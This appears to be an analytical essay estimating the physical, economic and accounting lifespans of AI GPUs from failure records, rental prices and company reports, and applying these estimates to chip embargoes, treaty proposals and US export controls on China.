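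Errors also cluster on a few bad chips. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, included testing periods and a third type of GPU. Excluding the worst chips from its calculation nearly tripled the average time between errors on a machine, from 67 to 190 hours.

Six replacements are too few to estimate the annual replacement rate precisely. The 95% interval runs from 0.1% to 0.9% a year for the A100s and from 0.1% to 3% for the H100s. Operating conditions on Delta are also mild. Liquid cooling keeps the chips at around 40°C, and average utilisation was 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s, well below what a commercial operator would want.

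The figures leave out an initial testing phase in which staff fixed or replaced a lot of defective hardware. Electronics typically follow a bathtub curve, with many failures at first, few in mid-life and more again as parts wear out. Leaving out the first phase is reasonable for a holder whose deliveries have ended, because most of its chips will already have passed through it. The figures also don't cover the wear-out phase, which is a bigger problem. Cui and colleagues found no clear trend in the A100s' error rate over time, so those chips had not visibly begun to wear out by March 2025.

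Memory is the most likely weak point in newer chips. When an H100 finds a memory fault it can't correct, it replaces the affected row of memory cells with a spare. It has 512 spare rows, the same number as an A100, although Delta's H100s have 2.4 times as much memory. On average, an H100 went about ten years between uncorrectable memory faults, compared with 32 years for an A100. Delta's recovery mechanisms handled 92% of these faults on the H100s without disabling the GPU. However, row replacement failed eight times in the first five months, and both of the H100s that were replaced had uncorrectable memory faults.

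Interruptions still reduce computing power, even when every chip survives. Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long job on 800 GPUs with a 1% chance of a single failure per hour. The operator needed 160 extra GPUs to keep the job going if each recovery took 40 minutes, but only 40 extra GPUs if it took five minutes. Interruptions reduce the useful size of a stock by a roughly constant share and, unlike the loss of chips, don't accumulate from year to year.

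Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had a much worse record. It entered service in 2012 with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs. In 2016 they began to fail because silver sulfide was corroding a resistor on the circuit boards, according to the laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*. A GPU could therefore fail because of a part that costs almost nothing, even if its expensive processor was in perfect condition.

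By early 2017 Oak Ridge had replaced roughly 8,500 of the GPUs, or 45%. It did so pre-emptively because so many were failing, according to *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*, by Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues. Oak Ridge would have replaced them all, but Nvidia had stopped making the part. The company helped identify the GPUs most likely to fail, and Oak Ridge used its limited supply of replacements on those. Counting all 8,500 as losses gives a survival rate of about 0.87 a year over a little more than four years, which is too low because many of them still worked when staff removed them.

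The failure records suggest a lower rate. *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical study that tests a failure-prediction method on Titan's data, covers 19,319 GPUs, including replacements. Of these, 1,127 first failed by losing contact with the rest of the computer and 3,093 by developing an uncorrectable memory error, about 22% in total. The original analysis, by Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020), covers more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation, which puts the rate of first failures at about 4% a year. Not all of these failures were permanent.

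Heat strongly affected how long GPUs lasted on Titan. Those in the top cage of each cabinet, farthest from the cool air, failed sooner than those at the bottom, and GPUs that ran more jobs also failed more often. An owner who expects no replacements can therefore make chips last longer by running them cooler and less hard, but will get fewer calculations from them each year.

### Where the one-to-three-year figure comes from

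Many articles about AI investment repeat the claim that data-centre GPUs last only one to three years. It goes back to 2024, when Tech Fund, an investor who posts on X, quoted a person described as a principal generative-AI architect at Alphabet. This person said that GPUs in cloud data centres usually run at 60% to 70% utilisation, and that at this rate they last one or two years, three at most.

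Shilov reported the quote with a warning that Tom's Hardware could not verify the person's identity. He still found the claim plausible, because chips that draw 700 watts or more put their materials under a lot of stress. Later articles left out the warning. A year later, Kshirsagar wrote in *Lifespan of AI Chips* that technical analyses had "converged" on one to three years, but his only evidence on physical wear is the quote from the same unnamed architect. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* repeats the same architect's quote and adds that even lightly used GPUs last at most five years.

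That source's figures are hard to reconcile with the replacement records. If half of all chips failed within eighteen months, owners would lose about 37% of their stock every year. Meta's run implies an annual loss of 9%, even if every GPU-related stop meant a dead chip. On Delta, 444 of the 448 original A100s had not been replaced after 895 days, so a three-year maximum lifespan would require nearly all of them to fail within the next few months. Most of Titan's GPUs lasted more than three years, even though their boards had a defective part.

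BGR also reports a counterexample from Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, who says the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs are running at 100% utilisation. This shows that some chips last that long under heavy use, but not how many chips of the same age have failed, since a fleet that has lost half its chips can still run the rest at full utilisation. Google also rents out TPUs and benefits if customers think they are durable.

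The architect may have been talking about how soon an owner wants to replace a chip, which would make one to three years less surprising, though still short. No published failure data support one to three years as a physical limit.

### How fast new generations overtake old ones

Nvidia's data sheets give the peak speed and power use of each generation. The speeds below are in trillions of calculations per second, using the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use to train models. The K80 predates 16-bit arithmetic, so its speed is for 32-bit calculations.

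| Chip | Announced | Peak speed | Watts | Speed per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K80 | 2014 | 9 | 300 | 0.03 |
| P100 | 2016 | 21 | 300 | 0.07 |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 300 | 0.4 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 400 | 0.8 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 700 | 1.4 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 1,000 | 2.3 |

The largest jump came with the V100, when Nvidia added circuits designed for the matrix multiplications in AI. Since then each generation has roughly doubled speed per watt. Speed per chip has risen faster, partly because Nvidia's chips have become larger and use more electricity.

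Newer chips also cost more, so speed per dollar rises less than speed. An A100 cost perhaps $10,000 to $15,000 when new. Kshirsagar puts the price of an H100 at roughly $30,000, so it was three times as fast as the A100 but offered only about 30% more speed per dollar. The B200 offered nearly twice the H100's speed per dollar, at the price of $30,000 to $40,000 that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, suggested in 2024.

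Peak speed is only a rough measure of a chip's performance. During inference, when a chip runs a finished model, it spends much of its time moving data, so memory can matter more than arithmetic. Newer chips can also use shorter numbers, which take less memory and less time to process. These gains help explain why, according to Kshirsagar, the GB200, which combines two Blackwell GPUs with an ordinary processor, runs inference four to five times as fast as the H100.

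Since about 2024, electricity has often been harder to get than money, which makes old chips less worth keeping. One megawatt can run 2,500 A100s or 1,000 B200s, and the B200s would do 2.9 times as many calculations. An owner who has used up a site's grid connection can install B200s there only by removing other equipment.

The price of electricity matters much less than its availability. At Nvidia's conference in Berlin in October 2026, Huang said that a gigawatt of AI computing costs about $50 billion to build and earns about $40 billion a year, according to *Le GPU non perdono valore*, an article on the Italian technology site Multiplayer.it. That is about $4.60 of revenue per kilowatt-hour, more than fifty times what a large American customer might pay for the electricity. Huang sells the chips, so he has an incentive to be optimistic, but even a tenth of that revenue would cover the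 power bill several times over. An operator with spare power therefore has no reason to switch off an A100 just because a B200 is more efficient.

### When the K80, P100 and V100 left service

Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, rented out its oldest machines with Nvidia's K80, P100 and V100 chips for about six to seven and a half years. It stopped renting out the K80 and P100 machines in September 2023 and its main line of V100 machines in September 2025, between seven and nine years after Nvidia announced each chip. Azure had started offering the chips a year or two after their announcement. Google's cloud kept the K80 until May 2024.

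Software support ended at around the same time. CUDA is the set of programming tools that nearly all AI software for Nvidia chips depends on. Nvidia dropped support for the K80 in version 12, released in December 2022, and for the P100 and V100 in version 13, released in August 2025. A chip still works after that, and its owner can keep using the last version that supports it, but developers gradually stop making new software work with the old version. A commercial customer may then prefer to rent newer chips, while a government with few alternatives could pay programmers to keep the old ones useful.

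These dates are a better guide to economic life than the one-to-three-year claim, though they may not apply to the chips now in use. Cloud companies bought few V100s by today's standards, and power was easier to get, so there was less pressure to retire them. They may also have kept some running for customers who didn't want to rewrite their software.

### What it costs to rent an old chip

Rental prices show what customers will pay for a chip's work today. Amazon's cloud began renting out H100s in July 2023 at a list price of about $12.30 an hour per chip, with a minimum of eight chips. In June 2025 Amazon cut this by 44%, to about $6.90. At the same time, it cut the list price of an A100 by a third, from about $4.10 to $2.70.

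Smaller cloud companies charged much less, and less still to customers who committed for a year. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, put the price of a one-year H100 contract at about $1.70 an hour in October 2025. By then Nvidia had been shipping Blackwell chips in volume for most of a year, and many investors saw falling H100 rental prices as the start of a long decline.

The price of the same contract then rose nearly 40%, to about $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. Amazon had already raised the price of reserving H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory, by about 15% in January.

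The rise seems to have continued. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on a podcast on 12 October 2026 that even an H100 was worth more than a year before, because computing power was still in short supply. Feeley (2026), in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*, points out that he said this almost in passing, while explaining why Meta owns its data centres. Multiplayer.it reports that Elon Musk went further when presenting SpaceX's third-quarter results, claiming that old H100s now rent for more than they did when new. That may be true of some contracts, but the comparison depends heavily on which 2023 price he meant, since Amazon's list price was several times what large customers paid elsewhere.

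Silicon Data, a company that tracks chip prices, provides some independent support. According to Multiplayer.it, Silicon Data finds that A100s and H100s have kept far more of their value than they would if they lost it evenly over three or five years. It also puts the B200 at 158% of its original price. A price above the launch price is a sign that new chips are scarce, which raises the value of old ones too.

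Musk and the investor Gavin Baker offer another explanation, that better software makes each old chip more productive. If a developer gets twice as many answers from an H100 in an hour, that hour is worth more to a customer, provided the price of an answer stays the same. But the same software doubles what every other chip can produce, so the price of an answer should fall. The rent for an H100 rises only if demand for answers grows more than supply. That evidently happened in 2026, but the balance could change if AI companies cut their spending or chip factories caught up with demand.

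The price history is evidence against a short economic life. By October 2026, the first H100s were about four years old, past the three-year maximum, and customers were paying more for them than a year earlier.

### When an old A100 stops paying for itself

How long an old chip is worth keeping depends on the supply of new ones. A worked example shows this, using illustrative figures for rents and for all costs except electricity.

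Suppose a small cloud company rents out an old A100 at $1.30 an hour and finds customers 70% of the time, for an average income of 91 cents an hour. A server with eight A100s draws up to 6.5 kilowatts, or 0.81 kilowatts per chip. With 30% more for cooling and a price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs about 8 cents an hour per chip. If the building, staff, network and repairs add another 27 cents, the running cost is 35 cents an hour. The company has already paid for the chip, so the purchase price doesn't affect whether it is worth running. Keeping the A100 on earns the company 56 cents an hour, or about $4,900 a year.

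If the company has spare power, it should keep renting out its chips until the rent falls below 50 cents an hour (35 cents divided by 0.7) and no longer covers the running cost.

If the site has no spare power, it must remove A100s to install B200s. A server with eight B200s can draw 14.3 kilowatts, so each B200 replaces 2.2 A100s. If a B200 rents for $4 an hour, also for 70% of the time, it brings in an average of $2.80 an hour and costs 77 cents an hour to run. If it costs $50,000 with its share of the server, spread over five years, the purchase adds $1.14 an hour. That leaves 89 cents an hour, or about 40 cents for each A100 removed. An A100 is worth keeping only if it earns more than that after running costs, which requires a rent of about $1.08 an hour.

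Limited power thus more than doubles the rent below which an A100 is worth scrapping. The effect is smaller when new chips are expensive. If the B200 and its share of the server cost 58% more, in line with the premium Silicon Data reports, and the B200 still rents for $4, the threshold falls to about 65 cents. If the company can't buy a B200, the threshold returns to 50 cents, even if the site is full.

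### How companies account for their chips

A company that buys a server usually spreads the cost equally over the years it expects to use it, rather than reporting it all as an expense in the first year. This is called depreciation. If the server cost $C$ and has an expected life of $L$ years, the yearly expense is $C/L$. A longer expected life means a smaller expense each year and a higher reported profit, although the company has spent the same money.

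The four largest buyers all lengthened the estimated useful lives of their servers in the early 2020s. The figures below come from their annual reports and cover servers in general, not AI chips specifically.

| Company | Earlier life, years | Later life, years |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 4 | 6 from January 2023 |
| Microsoft | 4 | 6 from July 2022 |
| Amazon | 5 | 6 from January 2024, then 5 for some from January 2025 |
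| Meta | 5 | 5.5 for most from January 2025 |

In the same month, Amazon shortened its estimate of how long its servers last and Meta lengthened its own. Amazon said technology was developing faster, particularly in AI. It also retired some equipment early and took a charge of about $920 million. Feeley notes from Meta's annual report that the longer estimate reduced the company's 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and added $2.59 billion to its profit. The two companies may simply use their servers differently, but they buy similar chips, so management clearly has a good deal of freedom in choosing the number.

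In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, accused large technology companies of understating depreciation. He estimated that their AI equipment stays useful for two to three years and that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. His fund had recently disclosed options that would gain value if Nvidia's shares fell, so he stood to profit if investors believed him.

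Kshirsagar had made a similar argument a month earlier. He is a former antitrust litigator who directs the technology policy clinic at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, and has no evident financial stake. He focuses on competition, arguing that if Microsoft reports low costs for its chips, it can offer cheap computing to its partner OpenAI, and together they can win business customers who will find it hard to leave later. In his example, Microsoft spends $40 billion a year on computing hardware that lasts three years but spreads the cost over six. It therefore records an expense of about $6.5 billion a year, when it should record about $13 billion.

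This compares only a single year's purchases. If Microsoft buys the same amount every year, the gap in annual expense grows to $20 billion by the third year, when the expense is $40 billion with three-year lives and $20 billion with six-year lives. The gap closes by the sixth year, when both methods give $40 billion. Kshirsagar recognises that the benefit is temporary and expects it to last roughly three to six years. But if the chips were worthless after three years, Microsoft would have to write off the remaining half of their cost when it scrapped them, and the problem would come to light sooner.

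The weak part of his case is the chip lifetime. He relies on the anonymous architect for his claim about wear. His other argument, that Blackwell makes three-year-old chips uneconomic, would hold in the A100 example only if the site had no spare power, new chips were available at a reasonable price, and rents for old chips were low. Customers in 2026 were still willing to pay for old chips. He invited corrections in the article, and the later price data are a substantial correction.

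In a note to analysts answering Burry, Nvidia argued that customers depreciate GPUs over four to six years because the chips last that long, and that A100s from 2020 were still running at high utilisation. Burry replied that a chip can be in use without being profitable. This is correct in principle, but an owner normally switches off a machine that costs more to run than it earns, so high utilisation is some evidence of value. It doesn't show that the owner has earned back the purchase price, but that matters to shareholders and has little effect on how long the chip stays on.

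By October 2026 Huang had gone further, saying in Berlin that the cycle people once thought lasted four years was probably eight years or longer, according to *Nvidia* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. His reasons were that Nvidia keeps improving the software for chips it has already sold, and that so many companies can use them that an owner can always find another customer. Both reasons are plausible, but no H100 was much more than four years old when he spoke and the A100 was only six, so eight years was a forecast for both chips.

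Huang's incentives also change with the circumstances. In March 2025, when Blackwell was about to ship in large numbers, he joked that owners wouldn't be able to give away their older Hopper chips, such as the H100. Such a remark encourages customers to upgrade. Eighteen months later, many customers were borrowing to buy chips, and lenders wanted assurance that the chips would hold their value.

Other people who argue that chips stay useful for a long time also own chips or profit from their sale. Musk's SpaceX rents out computing power and prefers short contracts because it expects to renew them at higher prices. Baker invests in the industry. CoreWeave, a cloud company partly owned by Nvidia, depreciates its chips over six years. In November 2025 its chief executive, Michael Intrator, told CNBC that its A100s were fully booked, and that when a contract for a batch of H100s expired, the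 company rented them out again at 95% of the original price. The H100 example is more useful than a general opinion because it concerns an actual contract, although Intrator chose which one to mention.

Meta also reports higher profits if its servers last longer. Zuckerberg expects the company to keep using GPUs "for a while" after fully depreciating them, which would mean beyond 5.5 years. Feeley agrees and compares AI chips to railways and fibre-optic cables, which often outlived the companies that built them. Kshirsagar uses the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. After the telecoms crash of 2001, new owners could buy cables cheaply and use them for decades, whereas a buyer of three-year-old chips would have to compete with companies that use current ones. Kshirsagar is surely right that chips won't last as long as cables, but a three-year-old chip needs only a few more years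 of useful work to justify a six-year accounting life.

Feeley also calculates how the assumed lifetime changes the yearly expense. Zuckerberg put data-centre capacity at roughly $15 billion a gigawatt, which comes to $2.7 billion a year over 5.5 years or $3.75 billion over four. The difference is probably larger, because Huang's figure of $50 billion suggests that Zuckerberg was leaving out most of the chips. At $50 billion, the yearly expense would be $9.1 billion or $12.5 billion. With so much money at stake, each side's chosen lifetime deserves some suspicion, but the dispute is about profits, and writing a chip's value down to zero does not affect how well it works.

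### Three lives, three ranges

| | Range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Physical life | at least six to eight years for many chips; yearly losses between 0.4% and 13% | replacements on Delta and Titan; Google's old TPUs |
| Economic life | three to eight years | Azure's retirement dates; rents and the cost of scarce power |
| Accounting life | five to six years | annual reports of the four companies |

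The 13% figure counts every GPU that Oak Ridge removed from Titan as a loss, including those that still worked, so a well-run stock should lose chips more slowly. Without Titan's faulty resistor, losses of a few per cent a year are more likely, at least for the first six years. Nobody yet knows how quickly H100s will fail after that. The lower end of the economic range applies where power is limited and new chips are easy to buy. Owners with spare power or no access to new chips should be nearer the upper end or beyond it.

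## What happens to a holder's computing power when new chips stop arriving

A holder that loses a few per cent of its chips each year still has most of them three years after deliveries stop. The argument that ageing makes chips easier to control therefore depends mostly on the holder's falling share of the world's computing power. That share falls because other buyers keep adding new and better chips, even while nearly all of the holder's chips still work.

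### The share formula

Suppose a holder has a share $f$ of the world's AI computing power on the day deliveries stop. Each year it keeps a fraction $s$ of its stock, while the world's total grows by a factor $G$. After $t$ years its share is

$$f\times\left(\frac{s}{G}\right)^t$$

Suppose a holder has 10% of the world's computing power and loses 5% of its stock a year ($s = 0.95$), while the world's total grows 2.3-fold a year ($G = 2.3$). A 5% loss rate is slightly high for a well-run stock, judging by the failure records from Delta and Titan.

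| Years after the cut-off | Original computing power still running | World total (start = 1) | Holder's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 95% | 2.3 | 4.1% |
| 2 | 90% | 5.3 | 1.7% |
| 3 | 86% | 12.2 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 77% | 64 | 0.1% |

If a holder starts with a tenth of the world's computing power and receives no new chips, its share halves about every nine months. After three years its share is less than a hundredth, though 86% of what it started with still runs.

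Chip failures cause very little of this decline. If the holder's chips never failed, its share after three years would be 0.8% instead of 0.7%. If they failed at the same 5% a year but the world's total stayed level, its share would still be 8.6%. Even if the holder lost 13% of its chips a year, the highest figure from Titan, its share would be 0.5%. Uncertainty about how long chips last therefore matters a great deal for the size of the stock but hardly affects the holder's share.

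A cut-off lowers a holder's share only if others keep buying chips. Under a treaty that stopped production everywhere, $G$ would equal $s$ and the holder would keep its 10% share indefinitely.

*AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, does not subtract retired chips from its totals. According to its documentation, chips shipped in the last two years would make up a large majority of the world's computing power even if chips lasted forever. With 2.3-fold annual growth, their share would be 81%.

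Part of this growth comes from better chips and part from more of them. By Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia sold about a million AI chips in the third quarter of 2024 and about a million again a year later, but their combined computing power rose from 0.8 million to 2.4 million H100-equivalents, all because the chips were better. For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI's page of latest findings, *AI chips*, puts the number shipped in the third quarter of 2026 about 65% above the quarter before, while their combined computing power doubled, so most of that increase came from shipping more chips.

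Only the better performance of newer chips counts as obsolescence. Growth in the number of chips also shrinks a holder's share of computing power, but the same would happen with anything that other people were accumulating quickly, including uranium.

### Why a falling share matters less for plutonium

France has about 6 of the roughly 140 tonnes of plutonium in weapons or available for them, a little over 4%. If the other nuclear-armed states multiplied their stocks by twelve in three years, as the world does with computing power in the example, and France made no more, its share would fall below 0.4%. France could still build the same 1,500 or so warheads, and each would do the same damage.

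The relative number of warheads matters somewhat, because a rival with far more might consider a disarming first strike. But France would protect itself against this mainly by keeping its submarines hidden, and extra plutonium would help little.

A holder's computing power is worth less when a rival has more, because companies and governments use it to compete. A company with a tenth of its rival's chips can serve about a tenth as many customers with an equally good model, and has fewer chips for training the next one. An intelligence agency looking for flaws in an opponent's software is at a similar disadvantage if the opponent can run ten times as many AI agents to find and fix them.

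For uses that require only a fixed level of capability, the 86% matters more than the 0.7%.

### How fast the world's computing power is growing

The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch's April 2026 estimates imply about 20 million at the end of 2025. Epoch has also published several growth rates for different periods and chips. The last column of the table below gives the result of the share formula at each rate, for a holder that starts with a 10% share and loses 5% of its stock a year.

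| What Epoch measured | Growth per year | Holder's share after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips since 2019 | 2.3× | 0.7% |
| Sales by all major designers, 2022–2025 | 3.3× | 0.2% |
| World stock during 2025 | 3× | 0.3% |
| Computing power added each quarter since 2024 | 2.5× | 0.5% |
| Computing capacity, year to late 2026 | 2.6× | 0.5% |

The 2.3 in the example matches Epoch AI's long-run figure for Nvidia alone. The latest figure, from November 2026, is 2.6, so the example slightly understates how fast a holder would fall behind. The tripling in 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The 3.3 has a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1.

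The 3.3 and 2.5 figures describe chips sold each quarter. If sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, the cumulative total ends up growing at the same rate, so both figures are reasonable stand-ins for $G$.

These rates can change. Quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT set off a rush for H100s, and have grown 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. If growth dropped to 1.5-fold a year, the holder's share would still be 2.5% after three years. A crash in AI investment would therefore do more to preserve an embargoed country's share than any improvement in how it maintains its chips.

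H100-equivalents may also understate the effect, because new chips have improved even more in memory and in the links between chips, which matter when many AI agents work through long tasks. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run such agents grew 4.6-fold in the year that plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If growth continued at 4.6-fold a year, and the holder's chips were typical of the world's stock at the cut-off, its share of this capacity would be less than 0.1% after three years.

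### When some chips still arrive

A complete cut-off is rare. Suppose the holder still gets a share $a$ of all the new computing power that the world adds each year, whether it makes the chips, buys them or smuggles them in. If its chips fail at the same rate as everyone else's, its share next year is

$$f_{t+1}=\frac{s}{G}\,f_t+\left(1-\frac{s}{G}\right)a$$

With $s = 0.95$ and $G = 2.3$, old chips provide 41% of next year's world computing power and new chips provide 59%. A holder's share of the total therefore moves quickly towards its share of new supply. A holder that starts with 10% of the total and gets 4% of new chips each year has 6.5% after one year and 4.4% after three, and its share never falls below 4%.

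Because turnover is rapid, even a small leak matters. After three years, a holder that gets 4% of the new supply has six times the share of total computing power of a holder that gets none. To keep its original 10% share, a holder would have to add chips equal to 135% of its existing stock in the first year, and only 5 of those percentage points would replace failed chips.

### Chips and the machines that make them

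The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would give chip sales among members a presumption of approval, but would not do the same for sales of chipmaking equipment. The presumption means that a sale would go ahead unless the authorities found a reason to refuse it.

According to the notes to the draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, chips typically last only a few years, so a sale has a fairly short-term effect on what a country can do with AI. A factory can keep making chips for many years. A particular concern in the notes is that a country could join the agreement, build up its own chip industry and then withdraw.

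Suppose one country buys chips with 100 units of computing power, and another buys a factory that makes 100 units every year. If each loses 5% of its computing power a year, after ten years the chip buyer has about 60 units left and the factory owner has about 800.

Given the failure records, "a few years" is too short, since a country that withdrew might keep its chips running for a decade. An agreement that restricted AI training could also reduce demand for new chips. $G$ would then fall, and the chips already sold would keep their relative value for longer. The distinction between selling chips and selling a factory still holds, because the factory would leave its owner with more than ten times the stock. But the case for approving chip sales easily would depend less on chips ageing and more on inspection, since members would have to keep their chips in monitored facilities.

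Chip factories also age, and their machines need spare parts and visits from the manufacturers' engineers. A factory with old machines can make only old chip designs, so a country that relied on one would fall behind the rest of the world, though more slowly than a country with no factory.

Equipment also has the fewest suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. The treaty notes suggest inspecting these suppliers first. Countries outside the agreement could not buy chips or equipment, but they could still rent computing power from members, under inspection, unless members decided to stop that too.

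If inspectors could not prevent smuggling, the fallback in the notes would be to ban all production of new AI chips. That would leave fewer chips to divert, but the world would lose any useful work the unbuilt chips could have done.

### China's share of the world's computing power

US export controls on China come closest to a real test of the share formula. Estimates of China's share range from about 5% to 11%, depending on what the estimator counts.

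| Measure | China's share |
|---|---|
| Computing power that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips | just over 5% |
| The same, with a central estimate for smuggled chips | about 8% |
| Computing power that has ended up in China since 2022, including Chinese-made chips | about 10% |
| Electric power of the chips that Chinese companies own | about 11% |

The ownership figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The 10% figure comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which gives the United States 72% on the same basis. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gets 11% from Epoch's data by counting gigawatts. China's share is higher on that measure because its chips use more electricity for the same number of calculations.

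Smuggled chips are the largest uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

The figures also leave out chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, a practice US rules generally allow. A supplier can end that access overnight, leaving the company with none of its rented computing power.

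Epoch finds that China's share of ownership has fallen over time. The table below uses Epoch's sales estimates to show how. It compares the combined total for Huawei's Ascend chips and the Nvidia models designed for China with the total for all the AI chips that Epoch counts.

| Third quarter of | New supply for China, H100-equivalents | New supply worldwide | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 66,000 | 394,000 | 17% |
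| 2024 | 86,000 | 1,361,000 | 6% |
| 2025 | 135,000 | 3,892,000 | 3.5% |

China's new supply doubled in two years, while the world's grew tenfold. The 17% is probably unusual, since the Commerce Department tightened its rules in October 2023 and Chinese buyers had good reason to hurry. Epoch's data for 2023 also leave out Huawei and some American designers. The later decline is gentler when smuggled chips are counted. Using Epoch's central estimates for them, China's share falls from about 9% in 2024 to between 6% and 7% in 2025.

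If a complete cut-off had begun at the end of 2022, even a country that then had 20% of the world's computing power would have had about 0.5% three years later, because the world's total grew 3.3-fold a year. China actually had at least ten times that share because it kept getting new chips. It bought versions that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the rules, smuggled better ones, and made its own.

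### What Chinese factories add

On paper, Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the leading source of computing power in China. Epoch's sales data put Huawei's output at about 132,000 H100-equivalents a quarter for the last three quarters of the year. The figure is the same each quarter, possibly only because Epoch spread estimates for longer periods evenly. Smugglers brought in nearly as much, about 480,000 H100-equivalents over the whole year, or an average of 120,000 a quarter.

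Huawei's chips are less useful in practice than their peak speed suggests. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, badly documented and full of bugs. It predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

Huawei can still make chips under controls on finished chips, but other controls limit its production. US restrictions on chipmaking equipment raise the cost of large-scale production, and the supply of high-bandwidth memory limits output most. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If Huawei has to rely on Chinese-made memory, the figure could stay around 1% through 2028. Epoch also expects the gap in rated speed between the two companies' best chips to widen to about 17.5-fold in 2027.

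Nvidia supplies somewhat over 60% of the world's AI computing power, so if Huawei produces 4% as much as Nvidia, it supplies about 2.5% of the world's total. Suppose China starts with 8% of the world's computing power, receives nothing from abroad, and the world total grows 2.5-fold a year. If Huawei keeps making 2.5% of new supply, China has 2.8% of the world's computing power after three years, compared with 0.4% without Huawei. If Huawei's output slips to 1% of Nvidia's, China's share would eventually settle near 0.6%. How far a chip embargo can reduce China's share therefore depends on how well the controls on memory and equipment limit Huawei's output.

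The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar conclusion from assumptions that favour Huawei. It assumes the company makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even so, Huawei's output would equal only 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

Those figures hold only if Nvidia grows very fast. For Huawei's share to drop from 5% to 2% while it makes five times as many chips, Nvidia's output would have to increase more than twelvefold in two years, or about 3.5-fold a year. If Nvidia grew 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate for the industry, Huawei's share would stay at about 4%, which is still far behind, but the gap would not keep widening.

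### American policy on the H200

Since 2022 the United States has repeatedly tightened and loosened its limits on which chips China may buy. After the October 2023 rules, Nvidia designed the H20, which has about 15% of an H100's computing power. Chinese buyers bought almost $18 billion worth before Washington required a licence in April 2025. They paid roughly $80,000 for the computing power of one H100, which itself cost about $30,000. The H20 has fast memory and runs finished models better than this comparison implies, but Chinese buyers still paid much more for computing power because their access was restricted.

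The US government lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025. IFP, an American think tank, reports that Chinese regulators then banned purchases of the H20 and another reduced-performance Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, ostensibly to promote domestic alternatives. So American controls are only part of the reason China's legal chip imports fell.

The Trump administration has since allowed sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, with a 25% tariff, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). Officials must assess whether a Chinese order would divert chips from American customers and refuse a licence if it would, according to an IFP report on how to make that assessment. When factories can't meet demand, a chip sold to China may be one that an American company would have bought, so the sale can narrow the gap in computing power by adding to China's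 supply and reducing America's.

Congress, by contrast, has moved to tighten controls. The Chip Security Act, still pending in April 2026, would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorised locations. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several other export-control bills that month.

An H200 performs as many calculations per second as an H100, so one replaces nearly seven H20s. About 530,000 H200s would match the computing power of a year of Huawei's output at the 2025 rate and add more than a quarter to China's stock.

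By the share formula, a single sale of 530,000 chips would have little lasting effect on China's share of the world's computing power. The chips would be about 2.6% of the total at the end of 2025 and, if the total grows 2.5-fold a year, about 0.1% three years later. Repeated sales would have a larger effect because they give China a steady share of new supply, which over a few years largely determines its share of the total.

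American policy now allows some chip sales while holding back the best equipment, as the Scher agreement would. But under that agreement inspectors would monitor the chips after delivery, while the H200 rules provide no comparable check on what Chinese buyers train.

### Whether the controls have worked

The Council on Foreign Relations wants the controls to stay. It expects China's shortage of computing power to worsen as demand grows, and warns that H200 exports could significantly erode the American lead.

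Chatham House thinks export controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, because smuggling is widespread and developers can get better results from the same chips by improving their algorithms. It adds that a country benefits from putting AI to use quickly, which often takes only small models. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a highly competitive model at far lower cost than its American rivals.

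The two disagree more about what the chips are for than about the chips themselves. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit the computing power of Chinese companies, and DeepSeek's success is compatible with a fall in China's share of computing power. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that China can train competitive models because it has enough chips to supply a few priority projects. The shortage limits how many companies can work at the frontier, how many models they can train at once, and how many people can use the results.

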